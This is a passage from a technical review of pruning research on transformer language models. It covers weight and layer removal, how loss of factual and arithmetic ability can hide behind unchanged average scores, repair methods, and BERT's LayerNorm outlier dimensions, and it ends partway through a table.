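On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task from the head experiments, Chen and colleagues removed 70% of the weights and ran controls:

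| Subnetwork with 30% of BERT's weights | MultiNLI accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Chosen weights, pretrained values | 82.6 |
| Randomly chosen weights, pretrained values | 67.5 |
| Chosen weights, pretrained values shuffled within each layer | 70.1 |
| Chosen weights, new random values | 61.0 |

The full model scored 82.4. Both the choice of weights and their pretrained values matter, so a lottery ticket in BERT is a repaired model, not a small design that works from scratch. The last row doesn't rule out such a design, though, since those subnetworks were fine-tuned without being pretrained. Most of the tickets worked only for the task Chen and colleagues had used to find them. The exception was a subnetwork with 70% of the weights removed, found using BERT's original pretraining task of filling in missing words, which could learn the other tasks without losing accuracy.

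Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, asked whether the parts that pruning discards are useless. They built "good" subnetworks from the surviving parts, random ones of the same size, and "bad" ones from the discarded parts. When they pruned individual weights, the bad subnetworks remained poor even after fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.51 on nine tasks. When they pruned whole heads and feed-forward blocks, the bad subnetworks recovered to 0.67, and random ones mostly matched the good ones. (The bad subnetworks did get some help. The discarded parts were usually too few to match the size of the good subnetwork, so Prasanna and colleagues filled the gap with a random selection of surviving parts.)

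They also found that the surviving heads changed with the random seed used for fine-tuning. Agreement between seeds was only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone who interprets the surviving heads as the ones that do the task would reach a different conclusion with each seed.

### Essential sparsity

Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* that the search for lottery tickets, which requires many rounds of training, is mostly unnecessary. They deleted the smallest weights of a pretrained model in a single step and then fine-tuned what remained. Removing 21.5% of BERT's weights this way did not lower its performance on any of their tasks. As they removed more, performance changed little at first and then fell quickly. They called the proportion of weights removed at the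 start of this rapid decline the model's essential sparsity.

Formally, the turning point is the largest proportion of weights one can remove while staying within 1% of the full model's score. Any declining curve has such a point, even a straight line, so the evidence for a sharp turn is the shape of the measured curves, not the definition. The turning point also varies with the difficulty of the task.

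Up to that point, the selection of weights had a cosine similarity of more than 98% with that of the lottery tickets. Choosing the weights required no training, but the scores come from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning makes a large difference for OPT-1.3B, which both Jaiswal and colleagues and Frantar and Alistarh pruned. Without it, removing half of the model's weights by magnitude raised perplexity from 14.62 to about 17,000.

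Fine-tuning also helps models pruned with better scores. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the half-pruned LLaMA-7B for up to three days on four GPUs, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the original model's. Some of the damage may be fixable without training. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that pruning shifts the overall statistics of the remaining weights, and that lightly correcting this shift lowers perplexity in many Llama and Qwen models.

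### How much current models tolerate

For most models, removing about half the weights is still near the limit for unstructured pruning without retraining. With 70% removed, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 29.65 even after a weight adjustment like SparseGPT's. *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) reports perplexities on three datasets of 76 to 148 for the small Qwen3-0.6B with 70% removed, and about 2,300 to 28,000 with 90% removed.

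Model families also differ in how well they tolerate pruning. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, used Wanda to remove half of the weights from several 7-billion-weight models. Mistral's perplexity rose from 6.32 to 7.26, while Falcon's nearly doubled, from 19.93 to 38.93.

Larger models still tolerate more pruning, at least when it removes whole structures. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B's average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 71.1% at 20% pruning and to 66.5% at 50%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 63.0% and 47.6% at the same levels. Most structured methods break down at higher levels. When Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues tested removals of 50% to 99% on Qwen3 models, many methods produced infinite perplexity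 or failed to finish.

### What average scores hide

As with attention heads, harm on some inputs can cancel out gains on others, so average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, measured such changes in BERT by fine-tuning 30 pruned and 30 unpruned copies and comparing the two groups' majority answers on each test text. With half of the weights removed by the method that preserved accuracy best overall, the majority answer changed for 5% of sentence pairs in one dataset and 10% of film reviews in another. Any two groups of models would probably differ on some texts, but the share of changed answers generally grew as more weights were removed.

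Tropeano and colleagues stress that accuracy falls much more on these texts than on average. This is nearly inevitable, because texts on which the two batches agree can contribute little to the difference in accuracy. Their more informative finding is that the affected texts tend to be longer and more complex, so pruning does the most harm on inputs that were already difficult.

Perplexity can also hide the loss of factual knowledge. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a rare fact, and pruning cuts the probability of the correct token in those cases from 0.5 to 0.05. The model has largely lost these facts, but its average loss rises by only 0.023, which would raise a perplexity of 8.00 to 8.19.

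On the LLM-KICK benchmark, models pruned to 25–30% sparsity had severe losses on factual questions although their perplexity had barely changed, as cited by Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*. In their own experiment, a language model set how much to prune from each layer of Qwen3-8B. Removing about 43% of the weights lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 77.4% to 56.7%, and halved accuracy on factual questions, from 50.6% to 25.2%. Magnitude pruning in a fixed pattern left accuracy on the factual questions at only 1.3%, but it is a weak baseline.

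Damage from pruning can even look like an improvement. When Chrysostomou and colleagues used pruned models to summarise documents, automatic measures detected fewer unsupported statements than in the unpruned models' summaries. The pruned models also reused more of the documents' wording. A model that has lost some knowledge may have less to add to a summary, which helps in this task but would hurt when the answer isn't in the prompt.

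Long outputs reveal another kind of damage. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied Qwen2.5 models specialised in maths or code. They removed feed-forward neurons, each of which consists of one row of the gate and up matrices and one column of the down-projection matrix. They measured each neuron's average activity on the model's own task and on unrelated conversation and reading questions, and removed the neurons that leaned most towards the unrelated text. They also counted how often the model got stuck repeating itself and never ended its answer. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight models, in percent:

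| Neurons removed | Maths accuracy | Maths answers that never end | Code accuracy | Code answers that never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5 | 0.5 | 85.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 92.2 | 2.4 | 79.3 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 89.2 | 16.9 | 74.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 85.7 | 27.5 | 65.9 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 82.9 | 45.7 | 59.8 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 68.7 | 99.7 | 51.2 | 11.5 |
| 35 | 57.9 | 99.6 | 43.3 | 13.0 |

With 25% of its neurons removed, the maths model still got 82.9% of the problems right, but nearly half of its answers never ended. Most of these contained a complete solution followed by endless repetition, so they counted as correct. Siam and colleagues place the threshold for their models at 15–20%. That fits the maths model and the smaller code model, whose share of endless answers rose from 7.5% with 15% of neurons removed to 52.5% with 25% removed. The larger code model deteriorated more gradually. Fine-tuning fixed much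 of this. In the maths model with 30% of neurons removed, it reduced endless answers from 99.7% to 22.8% and raised accuracy from 68.7% to 80.6%.

### Why tolerance doesn't mean that knowledge is evenly spread

Pruning methods choose which weights to delete, so a model can survive the loss of half its weights without storing its knowledge diffusely, with a little in every weight. Imagine a layer in which only half of the weights affect the output. A good method could delete the other half without any loss of performance. It could also delete half of a layer in which every weight has an exact duplicate. The pruning result would be the same for both layers, even though they store information very differently.

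In real models, deleting weights at random does much more harm than deleting chosen ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on MultiNLI, random deletion lowered BERT's score by 15 points even after fine-tuning. Siam and colleagues also found that removing neurons at random was consistently worse than removing the ones they selected.

They then reversed the selection and removed the neurons most active on the model's own task relative to the unrelated text. Removing about 10% of neurons this way reduced accuracy on the task to nearly zero, while answers to the unrelated questions stayed fairly similar to the original model's. This is good evidence that the task relies more on some neurons than on others. It doesn't show that those neurons contain everything the task needs, because removing any necessary step would have the same effect.

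A much smaller set of weights can be enough to break a model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

This score is a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero, which Michel and colleagues also used for attention heads. It also measures how the loss responds to a percentage change in the weight, so a large weight with a moderate gradient can outrank a tiny weight with a steep one. Zeroing about 1,500 of the highest- or lowest-scoring weights in Llama-3.2-3B, one in every two million, brought the model close to zero on most of the study's coding, maths and common-sense tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by magnitude alone or gradient alone did far less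 damage.

Removing the lowest-scoring weights did as much damage as removing the highest-scoring ones, even though the lowest scores are negative, which should mean that removal lowers the loss. The formula is a linear estimate, which is reliable only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero changes it by 100%. The scores therefore seem to identify sensitive weights without predicting the effect of removing them.

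A collapse like this also does not show that the selected weights hold the model's knowledge of maths or code. Most of them were in the last layers of the models, and one damaged model answered a word problem by repeating the name "Greg". The weights may support something that every answer needs, such as the ability to produce coherent text. The same caution applies to the single weight in LLaMA-7B whose removal makes the model produce gibberish.

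## Removing whole layers

Deleting a layer removes both its attention block and its feed-forward block, which together hold more than 200 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Most trained transformers perform surprisingly well after losing one layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) deleted each of the 32 layers in turn from Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The model failed without its first layer, but deleting any other single layer barely raised its perplexity.

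### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version of the experiment on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of adjacent layers, without any retraining. After most of these changes, the model's top prediction still matched the intact model's for 72% to 95% of tokens.

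The first layer was the exception, because deleting or moving it spread the model's probability over so many tokens that its predictions were nearly useless. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Among the other layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one of them, so some layers seem able to run in either order.

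Even 95% agreement means a different top prediction for one token in twenty. These differences may not show up in a multiple-choice score, but an answer several hundred tokens long has many points where they could affect the result.

Lad and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to residual connections. In a network without them, each layer receives only the output of the previous one, so deleting a layer gives the next one an input unlike any it received in training. In a transformer, the next layer still receives everything that earlier layers put into the residual stream, so most of its input resembles what it received in training. Information can be pictured as taking many routes through the network, each of which passes through or skips any given layer. A model with 32 layers has $2^{32}$ such routes, and deleting a layer leaves half of them. On this view, training produces something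 like an ensemble of shallower networks, none of which is indispensable. A 2016 study of image classifiers, cited by Belrose and colleagues, supports this view. It found that networks tolerated the deletion of layers only if they had residual connections.

The first layer has a residual connection like the other layers, so these connections alone can't explain why some layers matter far more than others. Lad and colleagues think the first layer works as an extension of the embedding table, on which all later layers depend. In many models, early layers also create massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off values, and because its layers are smaller, but they couldn't separate the two causes.

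### Four proposed stages

From these results and some further measurements, which included Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages.

They call the earliest stage detokenization, in which the model joins tokens into words and names. Consistent with this, heads in early layers put more of their attention on the previous five tokens than later heads do. The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model works out facts and properties that may be useful later. Earlier studies had found that simple classifiers could read such properties from the residual stream increasingly well across these layers.

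From about the middle of the network, the model turns these features into predictions, a stage called prediction ensembling. The evidence is that prediction neurons appear in these layers. These are feed-forward neurons whose output weights strongly raise the probability of particular tokens, and their number peaks about 85% of the way through the model. In the last few layers, suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues call this final stage residual sharpening and suggest that it removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

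One test of whether neurons work together used classifiers trained to tell from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that read several neurons did better than those that read one, which shows that the neurons carry complementary information, though the model may not combine it as the classifiers do.

The evidence for the boundary between the middle stages comes partly from the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. By this measure, the first half of a model makes little progress towards its prediction. However, Belrose and colleagues had found the logit lens unreliable. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it produced no sensible predictions before layer 21, whereas their own tool, which first passes the stream through a linear map fitted for each layer, produced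 them earlier. Some of the apparent change halfway through may therefore be an artefact of the logit lens. Lad and colleagues also warn that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so a particular token may follow a different course.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives independent support for the ensemble idea. The paper measured how skipping a layer affected all later ones and found that computations in the second half of the network depended little on each other. It also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and those of a deeper one. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers instead of adding new kinds of work at the end.

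### Removing the layers that change least

If a layer hardly changes the residual stream, deleting it should do little harm. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned this into a score called Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i^\top x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1}\rVert}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after layer $i$, averaged over tokens. A layer that doesn't change the stream's direction scores 0.

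The score depends on how large the stream already is. Suppose a layer adds the vector (0, 1). If the stream was (1, 0), it becomes (1, 1) and the score is 0.29. If the stream was (10, 0), it becomes (10, 1) and the score is 0.005. Pre-norm models don't rescale the stream itself, so it tends to grow with depth, and later layers change it relatively little. *Void in Language Models* (2025) calls the resulting weakness of deep layers the "Curse of Depth".

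Men and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring layers all at once, without retraining. Llama-2-7B lost 27% of its weights this way but kept 86% of its average benchmark performance. Its MMLU score fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, though its summarization score fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Deep layers generally contributed little, but removing the last one raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, mostly because of its feed-forward block. Removing only that block raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only the attention block raised it to 7.65.

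Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a single block of consecutive layers. They chose the block across which the direction of the residual stream changed least, then briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text, which they called healing. As they removed more layers, MMLU scores stayed almost flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about 20% of layers in Qwen models, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45–55% in Llama 2 models. The healed models' loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with the number of layers removed, with no jump where MMLU scores collapsed.

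They also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything first. The results were poor before healing but nearly as good as with the chosen block afterwards, which suggests that the choice of layers matters less after some healing. That conclusion needed a stronger test, because nobody knew how far either choice was from the best one.

### Trying every combination

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used brute force to find the best layers to remove. They divided four models into groups of two consecutive layers and tested every combination of up to six removed groups, or up to four in the largest model, Qwen3-14B. Including a finer search on Qwen3-1.7B, they tested about 53,000 pruned models and scored each one before and after a simple repair.

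Su and colleagues call a group of layers critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity on Wikipedia text, which means the loss rises by more than ln 2, or about 0.69. Qwen3-1.7B has 4 critical groups out of 14, Gemma-3-4B has 5 out of 17, Llama-3.1-8B has 3 out of 16, and Qwen3-14B has 3 out of 20. The critical groups are usually the first ones, and every optimal combination kept them.

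For two groups $i$ and $j$, the interaction is the part of the damage that their separate removals don't predict:

$$\mu(i,j) = c(i,j) - c(i) - c(j)$$

If removing one group raises the loss by 0.10, removing another raises it by 0.15, and removing both raises it by 0.45, the interaction is 0.45 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.20. Removing both raises perplexity by 57%, compared with 28% if the two loss increases simply added. Interactions can also be negative. If removing either of two critical groups raises the loss by 3 but removing both raises it by only 4, the interaction is −2, because the first removal has already ruined the predictions.

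Among the non-critical groups, interactions were positive on average and strongest between neighbours. They faded with distance and were close to zero beyond about ten layers. This makes a contiguous block a bad choice. Four neighbouring groups contain six pairs, all close enough to interact, while four widely spaced groups may contain none. The table gives the percentage by which the perplexity of the best block exceeds that of the best combination, when there is no repair:

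| Model | 3 groups removed | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

From four removed groups on, the best combination always consisted of two or three separate runs of layers.

It isn't clear why neighbouring groups interact. Replacing each missing group with its average output didn't remove the interaction, so the loss of a constant offset isn't the cause. The interaction also didn't depend much on how far later layers compensated for the missing output, a form of self-repair. Nearby layers may instead do overlapping work, so that either can compensate for the loss of the other, much like duplicate attention heads. This would also fit the finding that later layers depend little on each other's output.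 The evidence is mixed, since at a given distance, groups with more similar outputs interacted more strongly in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Gemma-3-4B.

### Bridging the gap with a linear map

The repair in this experiment comes from an earlier method called ReplaceMe and requires no training. Consider the last layer before a gap. Let $m_t$ be the output of its feed-forward block for token $t$, and $y_t$ the stream just before that output joins it. Let $h_t$ be the stream that the intact model would have after the missing layers. The method fits a matrix $T$ so that

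$$y_t + m_t T \approx h_t$$

with the smallest total squared error over a sample of text (plus a small penalty on large entries in $T$). In the Llama and Qwen models, one can multiply $T$ into the layer's down-projection matrix, so the repaired model has no extra weights. A gap that starts at the first layer has no earlier layer to adjust, so this method can't repair it.

With this repair, the best combination was either one block or a block and one other run. Su and colleagues explain that a single map fits the joint effect of everything missing from a gap, including the interactions between neighbours. Several gaps need several maps, and the method fits each map as if the rest of the model were intact, so the errors of one disturb the others. These are the perplexities after removing six groups, or 12 layers:

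| Model | Intact | Best choice without repair | Same layers removed, then repaired | Best choice with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |

The repair recovers a great deal of the lost performance, which means that much of what these layers contribute to predicting this text is close to a linear function of what the model has already computed. But even the best repaired model has 1.6 to 2.9 times the original perplexity, so each of these sets of 12 layers was contributing something.

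The choice of which layers to remove matters less after further training, but it still matters. Su and colleagues used two methods to choose 12 layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B. ReplaceMe's usual rule, which picks the block with the most similar input and output, gave a perplexity of 94.0 after repair. A search that added one layer at a time to the set being removed, testing each candidate after repair, gave 34.4. Fine-tuning for 200 steps lowered the perplexities to 39.4 and 27.4, respectively.

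### Why layers have no fixed order of importance

Researchers often rank layers by removing each one alone, or by a score such as Block Influence. If layers interact, no such ranking can guarantee the best set to remove. When Su and colleagues removed the four groups with the smallest individual effects, perplexity was 33% above the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. These groups tended to be close together, and removing nearby groups together does the most harm. A ranking that suits a pruned model may also no longer suit it after repair.

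The measure of performance can matter more still. Su and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and repaired the gaps:

| Method of choosing layers | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 13.7 | 68.4 |
| Lowest Block Influence | 39.4 | 67.1 |
| Search for low perplexity | 22.6 | 27.0 |

The pruned model that predicts Wikipedia text better scores close to chance on MMLU. The search for low perplexity removed middle layers that matter little for Wikipedia text but a great deal for MMLU, whereas Block Influence selected deep layers for removal. When Su and colleagues searched for a high MMLU score instead, the model kept 67.6%. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites another group's similar finding that the set of layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models changes substantially with the selection objective.

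Scores based on similarity are also more reliable for some models than for others. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that removing layers by Block Influence damaged Llama-2-7B gradually, while Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed abruptly after a certain number of removals.

Two layers can look interchangeable by one test and different by another. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two tests that measure how much a model's output probabilities change. The first copies one layer's weights over another's to check whether one layer can do the other's job. The second makes the two layers trade places to check whether their order matters. Neither test measures the effect of removing a layer. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests identified different layers as safe to delete, and deleting the layers chosen by the trading test raised perplexity several times less than deleting those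 chosen by the copying test. In Llama-3.1-8B, both tests led to about equally good choices.

### Sudden collapse

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer an explanation for the abrupt drop on multiple-choice tests. They used the logit lens to read the score of each answer option after every layer, and computed the decision margin:

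$$\mathrm{DM} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{correct}} - \max_{j \neq \text{correct}} z_j\right]$$

The margin is positive when the correct option scores higher on average than the best wrong one. In intact models it stayed negative for many layers and then rose sharply above zero, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this point the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. In the first layers, the same option is chosen for nearly every question. The choices vary more later in the Silent Phase, which suggests that these layers help prepare the decision even though the correct option doesn't yet score highest.

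They then removed layers one at a time, always taking the one with the lowest Block Influence. This removed mostly Decisive Phase layers at first and did little harm. Once pruning reached the Silent Phase, the margin stayed negative through to the output, and accuracy collapsed. The later a model's transition, the smaller the share of layers it could lose before collapsing (correlation −0.96). This correlation is less conclusive than it looks because it comes from several tasks on only three models.

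The order of removal also complicates the explanation. By the time the procedure reached the Silent Phase, the model had already lost many of its other layers, so the collapse might reflect the number of missing layers as well as their position. Removing single layers from the intact Llama-3-8B avoids this problem:

| Layer removed | Phase | HellaSwag (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | Average of seven tests (%) |
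|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Silent | 68.5 | 82.8 | 74.8 |
| 17 | Silent | 47.4 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| 18 | Transition | 65.0 | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| 19 | Decisive | 71.9 | 82.7 | 75.9 |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. Layer 17 stands out, but removing layer 16, also in the Silent Phase, did hardly more harm than removing layer 19. On three of the seven tests, even removing layer 17 did no more harm than removing layer 19. The damage therefore seems to come more from something in layer 17 that certain tests require than from a general fragility of the Silent Phase. A few attention heads could be responsible, as Bick and colleagues found for a sudden drop on MMLU in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

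Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning partly restored Llama-3-8B's positive margin after 37.5% of its layers were removed, but not after 40.6% or more were.

### Which abilities suffer first

Multiple-choice scores can hide losses that appear when a model has to write its own answer. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looked at questions that a model could answer in both formats before pruning. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still picked it from a list.

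Removing layers especially harms performance on mathematics. When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-70B, its scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag began to fall immediately. Its MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, so long answers alone don't explain the losses. The researchers suggested that deeper layers matter more for complicated computations than for stored knowledge.

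In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested arithmetic directly by giving models short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer, so the models didn't need to write anything long. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced accuracy. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. When writing code, Qwen2.5-7B often failed to close its brackets correctly without layer 23. Some of the most damaging removals left the text fluent, so repetition and rambling can't account for all the errors.

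These results support the idea that arithmetic is fragile, but not that it belongs to the deepest layers. In Llama the sensitive layers were near the middle, while in Qwen they were deeper. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B affected scores on a maths test over a wider range of depths than scores on HellaSwag.

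The lost abilities are also harder to restore. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on answers written by the intact versions. The pruned Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required written answers. Training specifically on GSM8K helped, though none of the models caught up with its original score:

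| Model | Intact (%) | A quarter of layers removed (%) | Best after training on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |

More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers had removed half the layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, the pruned model still did much worse than the original on the short sums and scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. Its developers reported stronger results after additional training on maths and code, so the ability may be recoverable with much more training than healing involves.

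## Disabling a few LayerNorm dimensions in BERT and its relatives

Kovaleva and colleagues severely degraded BERT-base's predictions by changing only 48 of its roughly 110 million parameters, all of them scales and biases in the normalisation steps. Deleting a layer, by comparison, removes millions of weights.

### Finding the outlier dimensions

Each layer of BERT has two LayerNorm steps, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. Kovaleva and colleagues concentrated on the second, called the output LayerNorm, which produces the vector that the layer passes on. In BERT-base that vector has 768 dimensions, so each output LayerNorm has 768 scales $\gamma$ and 768 biases $\beta$. In every layer they marked dimension $k$ if both its scale and its bias were at least three standard deviations $s$ from the mean:

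$$|\gamma_k - \bar{\gamma}| \ge 3\,s_\gamma \quad \text{and} \quad |\beta_k - \bar{\beta}| \ge 3\,s_\beta$$

A dimension that passed the test in at least half of the layers counted as an outlier dimension. BERT-base has two, dimensions 308 and 381 (counting from zero). By the published statistics, dimension 308 passes in 8 of the 12 layers and dimension 381 in 7. In layer 9, for example, the scales average 0.831 with a standard deviation of 0.042. Dimension 381 has a scale of 0.262, more than 13 standard deviations below that average, and its bias is almost 12 standard deviations above the mean bias.

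The paper describes the outliers as high-magnitude parameters, but the rule used to identify them also selects unusually small ones. The scale of dimension 381 is among the ten smallest in every layer. The scale of dimension 308 is unusually small in the first seven layers, the largest in layers 8 to 11, and the smallest in layer 12.

The rule also varied by model. For BERT-large, a dimension had to meet it in only one third of the layers, and for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the scale only had to be two standard deviations from the mean. Some dimensions that pass are not important, so *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) counted a dimension as an outlier only if removing it also did at least five times the usual damage on MultiNLI. This definition guarantees that removing an outlier dimension is harmful, so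 the original experiment, which chose dimensions by their parameters alone, is better evidence of their importance.

### Zeroing them in every layer

Kovaleva and colleagues set the scale and bias of an outlier dimension to zero in all 12 output LayerNorms, a total of 24 parameters per dimension. BERT is a post-norm model, so this erases the dimension from the residual stream at the end of every layer, including anything earlier layers stored there. The feed-forward block still usually receives some value in that dimension, because the next attention block can write to it and the LayerNorm after attention keeps its own scale and bias. The output LayerNorm then sets the dimension back to zero.

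As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen dimensions that weren't outliers, 1,000 times for each model. The table gives the cross-entropy loss for filling in masked words in Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Most damaging outlier disabled | All outliers disabled | Parameters zeroed for all outliers | Same number of random parameters zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 16 | 2.28 |
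| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.21 | 32 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 48 | 2.31 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 48 | 2.00 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 72 | 1.96 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 144 | 2.29 |

BERT-base's perplexity rises from about 10 to 93, and RoBERTa's from about 7 to 2,600. According to the paper's text, zeroing 24 parameters raises RoBERTa's loss by almost a factor of four, a figure that later work has repeated. But in the paper's table, zeroing 24 parameters multiplies the loss by 2.6, and reaching a factor of 3.9 requires zeroing 48.

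One test sentence praised a film for its blend of comedy, action and horror, with "action" masked. RoBERTa filled in "action" both when intact and with two random dimensions disabled. With the two outlier dimensions disabled, it filled in "dinner" and turned many of the unmasked words into nonsense, although it only had to copy them.

The same effect appears in other models that end each layer with LayerNorm. Disabling two dimensions raised ELECTRA's loss from 4.8 to 8.1 and XLNet's from 5.2 to 8.4. For these models, Kovaleva and colleagues tried every dimension and reported the ones that did the most harm when disabled, so the figures show how fragile the models are but don't test the detection rule.

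### Before and after fine-tuning

To see what the damage means for practical tasks, Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They disabled dimensions 308 and 381 either after fine-tuning or before it. These are some of the results, with changes in points:

| Task | Intact score | Random pair disabled after fine-tuning | Outliers disabled after fine-tuning | Outliers disabled before fine-tuning |
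|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B) | 88.8 | 0.0 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA) | 56.8 | −0.5 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| Relating two sentences (MultiNLI) | 84.1 | +0.3 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5 | +0.1 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | 89.8 | +0.1 | −13.0 | −0.7 |

The two dimensions affect tasks differently. Disabling only dimension 308 lowered the STS-B score by 23.4 points and the CoLA score by 2.2, while disabling only dimension 381 lowered STS-B by 4.4 and CoLA by 22.2.

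Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task and found the same basic result. Removing both dimensions lowered BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 58.4% (± 3.3 points). Its STS-B score fell even further than in the original experiment, from 89.0 to 35.7, but varied by about 15 points between runs, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. RoBERTa-base's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 87.6% to 44.9%.

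The last column shows that fine-tuning repairs nearly all of the damage. Across all the tasks, models that had the dimensions disabled before fine-tuning ended up 0.7 to 2.9 points below the intact model. So the dimensions are essential to the trained network as it stands, but it can adjust to losing them in four passes through a task's training data. However, Kovaleva and colleagues point out that even a BERT with random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well, so a good score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has regained its ability to predict words in general.

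### Size or position

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether disabling any equally extreme parameters would do the same damage by comparing the outlier dimensions of BERT-base with the largest scales and the largest biases from anywhere in the model. In each case they zeroed both the chosen parameter and the corresponding bias or scale for the same dimension in the same layer.

| Parameters zeroed | Loss with 24 zeroed | Loss with 48 zeroed |
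|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.31 | 2.32 |
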